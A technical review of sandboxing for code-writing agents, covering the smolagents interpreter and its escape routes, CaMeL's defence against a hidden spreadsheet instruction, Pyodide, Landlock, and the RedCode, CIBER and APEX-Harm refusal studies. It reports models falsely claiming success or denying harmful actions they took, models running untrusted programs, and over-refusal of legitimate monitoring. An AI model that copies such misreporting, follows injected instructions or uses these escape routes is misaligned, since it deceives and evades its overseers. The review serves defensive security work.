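Researchers had already used Python to help models with arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. According to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a method called CodeAct extended the idea to agents' actions. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for CodeAct partly on practical grounds: models see a lot of code in training, Python has packages for most jobs, and its error messages help a model correct itself. They also pointed out that one piece of code can pass one tool's output to another, or repeat a call for every item in a list. With JSON, the agent needs a separate action for each call.

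Their first experiment removed that last advantage by having each of 17 models make a single tool call in Python, JSON or a fixed text format, on tasks from the API-Bank benchmark. Python was the best format for eight models. One version of GPT-4, gpt-4-1106-preview, scored 82.7 percent with JSON and 76.7 percent with Python.

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. A model had up to ten turns, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with Python, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with Python and more than 7.5 with the other formats. This model had been worse at single calls in Python, so its gain probably came from combining calls rather than from knowing the language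 better.

Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but this includes two models for which all three formats tied, and one of those models solved no tasks in any format. No open model solved more than 15.9 percent of the tasks in any format. Python's 20.7-point lead with GPT-4 amounts to 17 tasks. The ten-turn limit favoured whichever format needed fewer turns.

The result mostly holds for newer models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 function-calling problems. Python matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 72.2 percent with JSON and 82.8 percent with Python. The other three scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 81.9 to 55.0 percent. These three often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed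 a real line break, which caused syntax errors. The test checked only which calls a model made, and its tools returned no real data, so it could not show whether code helps a model use the results of its calls.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used simulated company services that did return data. With scripts instead of JSON calls, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 85.7 to 99.2 percent and Nemotron-3-Nano's from 36.1 to 55.5. A third model, Gemma 4, gained too little to rule out chance. All three used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens.

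Those gains depended on telling the models the format of each tool's results. Without that information, Gemma's success rate with scripts fell from 89.1 to 66.4 percent and Nemotron's from 55.5 to 16.0, so both did worse than with JSON. Qwen's barely changed. An agent that makes one call at a time can see a result before deciding how to use it, but a script has to name the result's fields in advance. CaMeL has a more severe version of this problem.

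### How smolagents runs a piece of code

Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open AI models, publishes smolagents, an open-source library for agents that act by writing Python code. Its local interpreter does not pass the model's code to CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes what it does instead.

The interpreter parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure. For `total = price * 3`, the tree has an assignment at the top, a multiplication below it, and `price` and `3` below that. The interpreter then works through the tree one operation at a time. It looks up `price`, multiplies it by three and stores the result as `total`, which the next step can use. If it reaches an operation its developers have not defined, it raises an error.

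By default, the model's code can import only 11 standard modules, including `math`, `statistics` and `datetime`, but a developer can allow others.

The interpreter also stops a `while` loop after a million iterations and gives the model an error that includes the limit. In version 1.25.0, it stopped code after 30 seconds by default and kept at most 50,000 characters of printed output.

The cap on loops can stop legitimate work, such as a `while` loop over two million rows. If the developer has allowed NumPy, the model can add up two million numbers in a single call, because the interpreter evaluates only the model's own code and lets libraries run as usual. This also weakens the limits as a safeguard. Hugging Face gives the example that if a developer allows Pillow, an image library, a short loop could fill the disk with thousands of images without breaking any rule.

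### A harmless analysis and a forbidden import

Suppose an application has put the text of sales.csv into a variable called `text`, and the user asks for the average amount. The model might begin with Python's standard module for CSV files:

```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.DictReader(text.splitlines()))
amounts = [float(row["amount"]) for row in rows]
print(sum(amounts) / len(amounts))
```

The `csv` module cannot harm anything here, but it is not on the default list. Going by Hugging Face's example for another module, the model would see something like this, with the permitted modules in the brackets:

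```
Code execution failed at line 'import csv' due to: InterpreterError:
Import of csv is not allowed. Authorized imports are: [...]
```

This is more helpful than a `ModuleNotFoundError` because it shows that a rule blocked the import and lists what the model can use instead.

The model will probably split the lines itself:

```python
lines = text.replace('"', "").splitlines()[1:]
amounts = [float(line.split(",")[1]) for line in lines]
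print(sum(amounts) / len(amounts))
```

The replacement code still raises an error on the original file, because `float` cannot convert "pending" to a number. But suppose the file has no pending sale and one amount reads `"1,250"`. The `csv` module would have kept the cell whole, and `float` would have raised an error. The replacement code removes the quotation marks, splits the number at its comma and counts the sale as 1. The import rule has led the model to write code that gives a wrong result without raising an error.

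A developer can avoid this by allowing `csv`, or pandas for larger jobs. But pandas can also write files, and the interpreter does not check what a library does internally. A model allowed to compute a mean with pandas could therefore also overwrite sales.csv.

### Why restrictions inside Python are hard to secure

Running Python code can examine almost everything around it, a feature called introspection. Starting from a value, code can find the value's type, then related types and functions, and then the modules that define them. In smolagents, the values used by the model's code are ordinary Python objects in the same process as the application, so these links still exist and the interpreter's rules have to block code from following them.

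The `random` module, for example, is on the default list, but it holds a reference to `os`, the module for operating-system functions, which can start a shell. The smolagents interpreter checks for this route and raises an error that names the forbidden module. To be secure, it would have to block every such route, and each allowed library adds new ones. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* makes the same point about filters that search code for dangerous names. A filter that catches `os` may miss `subprocess` or a path through another package's internals.

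Researchers have found ways to escape the smolagents interpreter. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes one in version 1.14.0. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports an incomplete fix for another.

For a while, Hugging Face's documentation was inconsistent about how far to trust the interpreter. In March 2025, *Secure code execution* warned that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure, but the manual for version 1.25.0, *Python code executors*, still called the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code". Hugging Face replaced that phrase with "not a security sandbox" in the manual for version 1.26.0. The project page for the same version, *smolagents*, adds that code can bypass the restrictions and that developers must not use them as a security boundary. It recommends Docker containers or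 a hosted sandbox from E2B, Modal or Blaxel.

The interpreter is still useful against accidents, such as an endless loop or an import the developer didn't intend. It offers little protection against a prompt injection written by someone who knows Python well, or against a model that keeps trying other ways around the restrictions.

Even when code runs in a separate sandbox, data passed into or out of it can create security risks. Hugging Face warns about pickle, a Python format for saving objects, because loading a pickled object can run code. If an application loads such an object from the sandbox, hostile code can run outside it. Newer versions of smolagents turn pickle off by default. Access keys passed into the sandbox can also be exposed. In version 1.13.0, an agent that directed other agents had to run entirely inside the sandbox, and Hugging Face's example passed it a key for calling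 the model. Code written by the model could then have read that key.

#### A separate interpreter

The software company Pydantic has tried to avoid the introspection problem by writing a new interpreter, *Monty*. It runs a subset of Python on its own virtual machine rather than on CPython, so the model's code has no hidden `os` module to reach. The code can access files and the network only through functions that the developer supplies. Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a release in May. Monty's time and memory limits appeared to work, and code that used unsupported features generally produced clean errors.

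Monty supports much less of Python than smolagents does. According to a May 2026 description, it can't use third-party libraries such as pandas. The model can combine tool results and do arithmetic, but it would have to write the methods for any serious statistical analysis from scratch.

Monty's main attraction besides security is speed. Pydantic reports that it takes 1.2 milliseconds to provide a new sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 900 for Docker. The comparison favors Monty because it takes a sandbox from a pool that is already running, while Docker starts from nothing and reruns the earlier commands each time. The developers still label Monty experimental.

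### CaMeL and a spreadsheet with a hidden instruction

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. CaMeL also has its own Python interpreter, but its most important rules concern where data came from and who may see it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to total the sales in a spreadsheet and email the result to the northern region's manager, whose address is somewhere in the notes. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the notes telling the agent to use an outside address.

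CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request but never the spreadsheet. It writes a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```python
sheet = read_file("sales.xlsx")
total = sum(row["amount"] for row in sheet["sales"])
address = extract("northern manager's email", sheet["notes"])
send_email(to=address, body=f"Total sales: {total}")
```

The `extract` function calls the other model, which reads the notes but cannot use tools. The hidden instruction reaches only this model, so it cannot add a step to the program, but it can still make the model return the attacker's address.

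To catch this, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The total comes from the spreadsheet, so its label might allow only the company's staff to read it, and the email's text inherits that label. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns allow or deny. A sensible policy here would require that the recipient be allowed to read the text. The interpreter would then allow an email to the manager but block one to the attacker.

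The policy would not block the email if the hidden text redirected it to a different employee who was also allowed to read it. It also would not detect a false sales figure in the spreadsheet, because CaMeL limits what injected text can make the agent do but does not check whether a file's contents are true.

The separation between the models also weakens when the user lets a document determine what the agent does. One task in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies turned off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's text determined which tools were used, and two attacks succeeded. The CaMeL paper excludes a related case from the attacks it aims to stop, in which a user asks the agent to make a payment and a document supplies the details.

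### What CaMeL costs

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences against prompt injection. The underlying model resisted all of the selected older attacks, even without a defence. Of the newly generated attacks, 17.5 percent succeeded without a defence and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence compared. But the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks with CaMeL. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5 percent of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks, so most of the tasks were feasible.

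All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 cases. One or two attacks would then account for the difference in security between CaMeL and PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be explained by one or two cases.

*The LLMbda Calculus* found a similar trade-off. Its CaMeL runs blocked every attack with the policies on, but the agent's task success rate collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5, so keeping the planner away from the data was not enough to stop them. The paper also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without the drop in completed tasks.

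CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for data it cannot see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a full description of what each tool returns before it could do reasonably well. These descriptions are fairly easy to write for a fixed set of tools, but harder for spreadsheets that users upload, because the columns can have any name and contain anything.

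Errors are hard to handle for the same reason. If the planner's program converts the amounts in sales.csv to numbers, it fails at the cell containing "pending", and Python's usual error message quotes that cell. Passing the message to the planner would expose it to text from the file, and the next file might have an attack in that cell. A system that keeps file contents away from the planner has to remove the quoted text. The planner would then receive only the fact that a conversion had failed, not that the sale was pending, so it would have little basis for deciding how to treat the row.

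### Python inside the browser

WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers can run inside the sandbox used for web pages. Pyodide, which began at Mozilla in 2018, is a version of CPython for WebAssembly. It runs nearly the whole language. Libraries run inside the sandbox along with the model's code, whereas in smolagents, libraries such as Pillow and pandas run outside the interpreter's restrictions.

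#### Libraries and missing features

NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Matplotlib and scikit-learn all work in Pyodide, so a model could analyse sales.csv with the same pandas code as on a server and get the same kind of traceback. Most pure-Python packages also work. Packages with parts in C or Rust need a special build, and until 2026 Pyodide's maintainers had to build and host more than 300 of these. Package authors can now publish such builds on PyPI. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, counted 28 packages with such builds there in June.

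According to Pyodide's *FAQ*, code cannot start other programs, use threads or open raw network connections. panel-live's *Known Limitations* reports that in panel-live, which runs on Pyodide, trying to start a program raises an `OSError` with the text "emscripten does not support processes". Emscripten is the software that adapts CPython to WebAssembly. Error messages like this are fairly clear, so a model can stop trying other ways to run the command. However, modules such as `threading` import normally and fail only when the code uses them, so some errors appear later than they should.

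Panel-live also gives a memory limit of 2 GB, less than half of what Anthropic's container offers, so large tables are a problem. Web requests go through the browser, which restricts requests to other sites, so a script that downloads exchange rates successfully on a server may fail in Pyodide if the exchange-rate site does not allow requests from other web pages.

#### Whose data remains exposed

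NVIDIA recommends Pyodide for applications that run model-written code on behalf of many users. The application's server sends the code in a web page to the user's browser, where Pyodide runs it. Malicious code therefore cannot damage the server or reach other users' data there. The browser also stops it from freely reading files on the user's computer.

The user's data within the application is less safe. Pyodide sends its network requests through the browser, and Python code can use all the functions that browsers offer to web pages. If the code runs in the application's own page, it may be able to read the uploaded spreadsheet and the conversation, or make requests to the application as the logged-in user. It may also be able to send this data to another site. The browser's rules on requests to other sites do not reliably prevent this, because they mainly control whether the page can read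 the reply.

The risk has therefore moved from the company to the user, who can be exposed just by opening someone else's spreadsheet. A developer can reduce this risk by running Pyodide in a separate page that has no access to the user's login, giving that page only the file it needs, and blocking its outgoing requests.

Running the code in the browser also interrupts the agent's loop. In NVIDIA's design, a traceback appears in the user's browser while the model runs elsewhere, so the application has to send the error back before the model can correct its code.

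#### Pyodide on a server

Pyodide is less suitable for servers. Willison, in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, notes that its developers do not support using it from Python on a server. Version 1.25.0 of smolagents could run it inside Deno, which can limit what JavaScript programs may access, but the manual for version 1.26.0 no longer lists this option. Monty's developers, who have a competing product, rate Pyodide's security as poor for this purpose because Python code in it can run any JavaScript, which leaves Deno as the only real barrier. Their objection is consistent with Pyodide's own description of how freely the two languages mix. They also measured a start-up time of nearly three seconds for Pyodide.

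### Comparison with an ordinary shell

| | smolagents interpreter | CaMeL | Pyodide in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Use part of Python and the libraries on a list | Write programs that call approved tools, without seeing the data first | Use nearly all of Python and the main data libraries, within about 2 GB |
| What it learns from a failure | The line, the rule and the permitted imports | Less than usual if the error contains text from a file | An ordinary traceback, if the application sends it back |
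| What it can enforce that a shell cannot | Rules about single Python operations, though code can bypass them | Rules about where an argument came from and who may see it | A ban on starting programs that also covers libraries |

CaMeL's rule is the hardest to reproduce in a shell. When a shell command reads an address from a spreadsheet and passes it to an email program, the address arrives as plain text, with no record that it came from the spreadsheet rather than the user. A harness could ask the user to approve every email, but this would only help if the user noticed that the address was wrong.

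A shell can block programs that are not on a list, much as smolagents restricts imports. This approach has a similar weakness, because many common command-line programs can start others. Pyodide avoids that problem because it can't start processes, but it also can't use programs that aren't available as Python packages.

CaMeL's policies apply only to tool calls made by its interpreter. If one of those tools is an unrestricted shell, a single approved command can read a file and send it elsewhere without returning to the interpreter, so CaMeL's labels on data no longer help. To keep that protection, a developer has to offer narrower tools or confine the shell separately.

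## RedCode: do models refuse the same risky act in Python and in Bash?

Restricted interpreters limit what a model's code can do. A model can also refuse to write or run the code, and some developers rely on this as a safeguard. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu et al., 2024) tested how much such refusals depend on the language by giving agents the same risky acts in Python and in Bash. The agents usually rejected the Python version more often, but the difference was small, and a single scenario accounts for the entire average gap.

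### How RedCode measured refusal

The test has 25 risky scenarios. Guo and colleagues took 12 from earlier safety tests and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Some involve obvious harm, such as deleting system files or sending them to an outside server. Others are closer to ordinary bugs, such as code that generates predictable encryption keys.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote a Python snippet by hand, had GPT-4 and Mistral-Large produce variations, and kept 30, for a total of 750. GPT-4 then translated the snippets into Bash. Five scenarios have no Bash version, for example because Bash lacked a library they needed, which leaves 600 Bash snippets across 20 scenarios. The researchers ran every snippet without an agent to confirm that it did the intended harm, and they repaired the translations that failed.

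An agent received each act in four forms: the code itself, the code with a few sentences urging the agent to run it, a short request in plain language, and a step-by-step description. This gives 120 tests per scenario in each language.

The agents worked in containers that the researchers had set up with files, running processes and access to specially made websites. After an agent finished, a script checked what had changed. If the act was to delete a file, for example, the script checked whether the file was still there. If the act would leave no trace, the script searched the output for text that only a successful run would print.

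In each test, the agent rejected the request, tried and failed, or succeeded in causing the harm. The failed attempts varied widely. Some agents explained the code without running it, some wrongly decided that a working web address was invalid, and some "repaired" the code in a way that removed the harm. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a Bash script to upload a file. The server returned an error, but the script still printed a success message, and the model reported that the upload had worked.

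OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the three agent frameworks in the study, blocks certain Python functions, and Guo and colleagues counted the resulting permission errors as rejections. Its high rejection rate therefore partly reflects these blocks, which apply even when the model is willing to run the code.

### The same acts in two languages

The study covered 19 agents, but its comparison of Python and Bash includes only the 12 that worked in both languages. These agents used 12 different models in one framework, ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning before each action.

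The published averages are not quite comparable, because they cover 25 scenarios for Python and 20 for Bash. One of the five scenarios missing from Bash gives an outsider remote control of the machine, and GPT-4 rejected it in 93 percent of the Python tests. The table uses only the 20 shared scenarios, so its Python figures are recalculated from the study's full results. Each model had 2,400 tests per language.

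| Model | Rejected, Python | Rejected, Bash | Harm succeeded, Python | Harm succeeded, Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 23% | 66% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 24% | 68% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 23% | 66% | 60% |
| Code Llama 13B | 17% | 15% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 12% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 13% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% | 79% | 74% |
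| Code Llama 7B | 12% | 17% | 60% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 12% | 17% | 82% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9% | 8% | 83% | 73% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 7B | 5% | 10% | 83% | 72% |

Nine of the 12 models rejected risky tasks more often in Python than in Bash. GPT-4 had the largest difference among them, at just over five percentage points. Three smaller models rejected Bash tasks more often, by about as much. Across all 12, the average rejection rate was 16.5 percent in Python and 15.6 percent in Bash.

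Despite the lower rejection rate in Bash, harm succeeded more often in Python for every model except Llama 3 8B, though for Code Llama 13B the difference was less than a percentage point. GPT-4o, for example, rejected fewer of the Bash tests but tried and failed in about 15 percent of them, compared with 5 percent in Python. The models may have been worse at Bash. Such failures offer little protection, since a better model, or the same model on another attempt, could succeed.

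### One scenario behind the gap

Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the higher rejection rate in Python, but test neither. Python tasks may seem more complex or risky to the models, or the models may know Python better and so treat it more cautiously. If either were right, we would expect a gap across many scenarios, but the full results don't show that.

In one scenario, a function that is supposed to be a calculator passes its input to `eval`, which runs text as code. The 12 models rejected 34 percent of these tests in Python and 11 percent in Bash. GPT-4 rejected 72 percent in Python and 7 percent in Bash. Across the other 19 scenarios, the average rejection rate was 15.5 percent in Python and 15.8 percent in Bash, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o each still had a rate about two percentage points higher in Python.

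The two versions of the calculator are not really equivalent. In Python, the input should be arithmetic but instead loads the operating-system module and starts a shell command, which looks like an attack. In Bash, the function receives an ordinary command, which a shell is meant to run. In Guo and colleagues' printed example, a comment in the Bash translation also marks one line as intentionally incorrect to match the Python version.

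GPT-3.5 rejected the Python code in that example because `eval` allows arbitrary code to run. It then ran the Bash code, which listed the contents of the same folder. Listing a folder is fairly harmless in either language, so the model seems to have reacted to `eval`'s bad reputation in Python rather than to what the code would do.

In other scenarios, models refused more often in Bash than in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected downloads from untrusted sources in 29 percent of the Python tests and 54 percent of the Bash tests, and GPT-4o rejected them in 2 percent and 20 percent. Fetching a script from the internet with a shell command is a well-known warning sign, which may be why the models were more suspicious of it in Bash. GPT-4 refused to flood other servers with data in 49 percent of the Python tests and 77 percent of the Bash tests.

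When the danger looked the same in both languages, the models rejected it about equally often. One scenario adds a destructive shortcut to Bash's start-up file, and the shortcut has to be written in Bash even when Python code adds it. Claude rejected all of these tests in both languages, and GPT-4 rejected 97 percent in Python and 98 percent in Bash. The language therefore seems to matter mainly because it changes how easy the danger is to recognise.

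The evidence has other weaknesses. The version of GPT-4 that translated the snippets was also one of the models tested. The ReAct prompt listed rejection as one of only four permitted actions, which may have led models to refuse more often than they would in an ordinary agent. The newest models in the comparison date from mid-2024, and the later studies below did not repeat the comparison with Bash, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models treat the two languages.

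### Code, requests and descriptions

The form of the request made a clearer difference than the language. In the Python tests, GPT-3.5 rejected 19 percent of the risky acts when it received the code, 10 percent when it received a short request, and 5 percent when it received a step-by-step description. The harmful act succeeded in 79, 69 and 88 percent of these tests respectively. The model rejected fewer short requests than code but also did less harm with them, probably because it had to work out the program without the plan that a step-by-step description gave it, and sometimes got it wrong.

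Urging GPT-3.5 to run the code raised its rejection rate from 19 to 34 percent, possibly because the pressure looked suspicious.

Guo and colleagues also showed how much a model can depend on surface clues. An OpenCodeInterpreter agent refused to fetch harmful web pages in 23 percent of tests when the addresses contained words such as "dangerous". It refused in 0.8 percent after the researchers replaced those words with random characters and left the pages unchanged.

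Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's rejection rate for Python code from 19 to 36 percent, but the harmful action still succeeded in 62 percent of the tests. When the model received step-by-step descriptions instead of code, the same instructions lowered the rate of successful harmful actions only from 88 to 83 percent.

#### CIBER's larger test

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) reused RedCode's 25 scenarios and added attacks, including prompt injection and fabricated conversation history. It ran 57,000 tests on six models. Three were small models built for OpenCodeInterpreter. The others, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, used OpenInterpreter, which gives the model direct access to a terminal.

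In CIBER, the harmful act succeeded in 62.5 percent of the tests with descriptions of code, 55.6 percent with plain requests and 48.4 percent with the code itself. Each form had about 18,000 tests or more, so the 14-point gap between descriptions and code is very unlikely to be chance. However, CIBER uses the same scenarios as RedCode, so it does not show that the pattern holds for other kinds of risky act.

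Ba and colleagues conclude that natural language hides the harm from defences that look for dangerous code. This explanation is plausible for a filter on the user's message, but less convincing for OpenCodeInterpreter's own filter, which checks the code before it runs and should receive much the same code however the user phrased the request. The model may be less likely to refuse requests written in prose, as in RedCode, and a detailed description also makes the task easier to complete.

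These figures include attacks that the model had no chance to refuse. In some of the OpenCodeInterpreter tests, Ba and colleagues swapped in harmful code after the model had answered. With plain requests, this attack caused harm in 76.5 percent of its tests. No model can prevent such damage by refusing if an attacker can change the code between the model and the interpreter.

GPT-5-mini, the newest of the six models, refused more often. Across the four attacks, it rejected 22.5 percent of plain requests, compared with 5.7 percent for GPT-4o. Harmful actions still succeeded in 48 percent of its tests.

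#### When models refuse words more than code

Models sometimes refuse harmful requests for prose more often than harmful requests for code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, mention an unpublished test of their own in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful. The models' refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower for matching requests to write a harmful program.

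This is compatible with RedCode and CIBER because the studies compared different things. Young and Moody varied whether the user wanted an explanation or a working program. In RedCode and CIBER, the user always wanted the program to run, and only the wording changed.

Young and Moody also reviewed 13 sets of prompts for testing refusal, including RedCode, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable. The sets cover different kinds of harm and use different criteria for what counts as a refusal. A higher refusal rate in one study than in another is therefore poor evidence that one model is more cautious.

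### Programs the model cannot easily read

An agent may also run a program that someone else has written. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 180 cases each, built from 15 tasks in investment banking, law and consulting. Each workspace contained between 115 and 328 files. A simulated colleague with access to the shared files planted harmful instructions or programs there. The colleague might want the agent to forward an email containing a one-time password, or to copy a client's confidential details to a shared folder.

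Yang and colleagues gave five of the models harmful programs in three forms: Python source code, which a model can read as text; compiled Python, which the interpreter can run but which is unreadable in a text editor; and Linux executables, which hold instructions for the processor. They used three methods to get the agent to run the program, and tested each of the 15 combinations of model and method five times per form.

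Readable Python led to harm least often, or tied for least often, in all 15 combinations. In one combination, a text file in the workspace contained an instruction to run the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did the harm in one of five runs when the program was readable, and in four of five with each of the other two forms. A difference that size could be chance in so few runs, so the consistency across combinations is stronger evidence than any single result.

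Models can inspect source code with a simple command and refuse to run it if they find something wrong. They need special tools to inspect a compiled file, and when the attempt fails they may run the file anyway. GPT-6 Astra tried to open an executable as text, got a decoding error, and ran the program in its next step. The error meant only that the file wasn't text, so it gave no evidence about whether the program was safe. Anthropic's Opus 5 did more checks on unknown executables before running them, so attacks that used executables succeeded against it less often than attacks that used compiled Python.

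The model also has to inspect a program before running it. In another run, Opus 5 sent two commands together, one to run a compiled program and one to examine it. The examination revealed the harm, but by then the program had downloaded and run a remote script. Sonnet 5 ran a readable Python program, which sent an email, and read the source fifteen messages later. It then said in its final answer that it had not run the harmful part, even though the email had been sent.

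#### When the user asks for the program

Models were much less careful when a user unknowingly told them to run a program that an attacker controlled. On average across the 12 models, 73 to 84 percent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the type. When the request came only from a planted text file, 29 percent succeeded. GPT-5.6 Terra and the related GPT-5.6 Sol did the harm in all 60 cases in which the user had asked for the program, even though some of those programs were in readable Python that the models could have checked first.

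Overall, the attacks caused harm in 8 percent of cases with Opus 5 and 58 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the choice of model can reduce the risk considerably. But in 4 of 15 cases, Opus 5 still ran a program the user had requested and gave the program the private information it needed.

A model can complete a task correctly even when an attack on it succeeds. In one legal task, Opus 5 ran a compiled program that printed only a message saying it was unavailable. The model assumed the program had done nothing, worked from the documents instead, and got full marks, but the program had already posted the attacker's link in the company chat. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score on the tasks, yet a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

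Yang and colleagues ran each of the 180 cases only once per model and did not compare Python with Bash. They explain their result by saying that models can read source code before running it, so a readable Bash script should have a similar advantage over a compiled program.

### Refusal and isolation in a data-analysis agent

The agent that tidies sales.csv could overwrite the only record of the pending sale from Python with `sales.to_csv("sales.csv")`. It could also write a cleaned copy and replace the original in Bash with `mv cleaned.csv sales.csv`, or run a colleague's compiled program that overwrites the file. A model might detect the problem in only some of these forms.

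If the agent can read the original file but cannot change or replace it, all three attempts fail. The operating system blocks them in either language, without having to classify the act as dangerous. This is the main reason refusal cannot replace isolation. RedCode itself relied on isolation. Harmful acts succeeded in 79 percent of GPT-4o's Python tests in the shared scenarios, but they ran inside containers set up for the tests.

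Refusal can also block legitimate work. GPT-4 rejected 36 percent of RedCode's Python tests that monitored the computer's processor and network use, though an analyst might reasonably want such monitoring during a slow calculation. With good isolation, a developer can let the agent do this without relying on the model to judge each case correctly.

As with Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, isolating the code does not limit tools that run outside the sandbox. Many of the harmful programs in APEX-Harm used the agent's own access to email, chat and shared folders. An agent that only analyses spreadsheets doesn't need to send email, so the developer can leave that tool out.

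## Confining a shell with the operating system: a Landlock sandbox

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) describes a sandbox that uses the operating system to confine Bash and needs neither Docker nor administrator rights. Su and Wen were training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to answer questions about files and edit them with shell commands, in at most six steps per task.

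Su and Wen state what the sandbox guarantees but don't include any error messages. The messages below are the ones Linux, Bash and Python normally produce.

### What happens to each command

Suppose the task's working folder, which Su and Wen call W, contains sales.csv, and the model sends a Bash command. A launcher starts the command in a new network namespace, which gives its processes their own version of the network. This namespace has no link to the outside, so the code cannot download anything or send the data anywhere. It also cannot use the network to reach a database or notebook server on the same machine. A program that tries a numeric address gets the error "Network is unreachable", and one that looks up a name gets the same ambiguous lookup failure as in OpenAI's shell tool.

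Linux normally lets only administrators create network namespaces, so the launcher also creates a user namespace, where an ordinary process has administrator rights limited to that namespace. Some Linux systems don't let ordinary users create user namespaces, and the sandbox would not start on them.

The new process then sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops programs such as `sudo` from running with more rights than the user who starts them. Recent versions of `sudo` name the flag in their error message, so the model can tell that repeating the command won't help. Ordinary processes must also set the flag to use Landlock, the next layer. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that a program with extra rights could otherwise run under restrictions it does not expect, which other code could exploit.

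Landlock is a part of the kernel that lets a process restrict itself. The process lists the kinds of action it wants to control, adds rules that allow some of them in certain folders, and asks the kernel to enforce the result. From then on, the kernel denies every listed action that no rule allows. Su and Wen summarise their file rules in two lines, in which P is the command with every process it starts, and P_ro is a fixed set of system folders:

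reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro

writes(P) ⊆ W

The code can therefore run Python from a system folder, but it cannot read the user's passwords or another task's files. When an action is blocked, shell programs report "Permission denied" and Python raises a `PermissionError`. Every program the process starts inherits the rules, and a process can add restrictions to itself but never remove them.

W is the only folder in which the code can create, change or delete files. The process switches to W before it runs the command, so a plain file name such as chart.png works. The agent can delete its own dataset inside W without getting an error.

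Having only one writable folder also causes surprising failures. Models often add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages, and `/dev/null` is a special file outside W. Su and Wen's published rules make no exception for it. If their code doesn't either, Bash reports "Permission denied" and never runs the command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar sandbox in which Python and common build tools ran unmodified once the rules allowed `/dev/null` and temporary folders such as `/tmp`.

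The launcher also connects the command's standard input to `/dev/null`, which is always empty, so a program that asks a question gets no answer instead of waiting for one. In Python, `input()` then raises an `EOFError`, which makes the problem clear, but shell commands can fail silently. If the model writes `wc -l $file` without setting `file`, `wc` counts the lines of its standard input, prints 0 and exits with status 0. With an open input, the command would have waited until the timeout, which would at least have signalled a problem.

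If a command runs for more than 10 seconds, a watchdog process outside the sandbox kills it and everything else in its session, including background jobs. This stops endless loops. A command that finishes normally returns standard output, standard error and the exit status. After a timeout, the sandbox returns only a symbol for "no result", without the partial output that OpenAI recommends passing on. Files saved before the timeout remain in W, though the last one may be incomplete.

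### Four ordinary actions

Suppose the agent tries four actions, each once with a shell command and once with a Python script started from Bash. The last is to delete /data/archive/sales_2025.csv, an old file that belongs to the same user and lies outside W.

| Action | Shell command | Python started from Bash |
|---|---|---|
| Read sales.csv and average the amounts | `awk` prints 125, with exit status 0 | pandas raises a `TypeError` because of "pending" |
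| Save a chart in W | The plotting program writes the file | Matplotlib writes the file |
| Install lifelines | `pip` cannot connect and finds no matching distribution | The same, since Python has to start `pip` |
| Delete the archived file | `rm` reports "Permission denied", with exit status 1 | `os.remove` raises a `PermissionError` |

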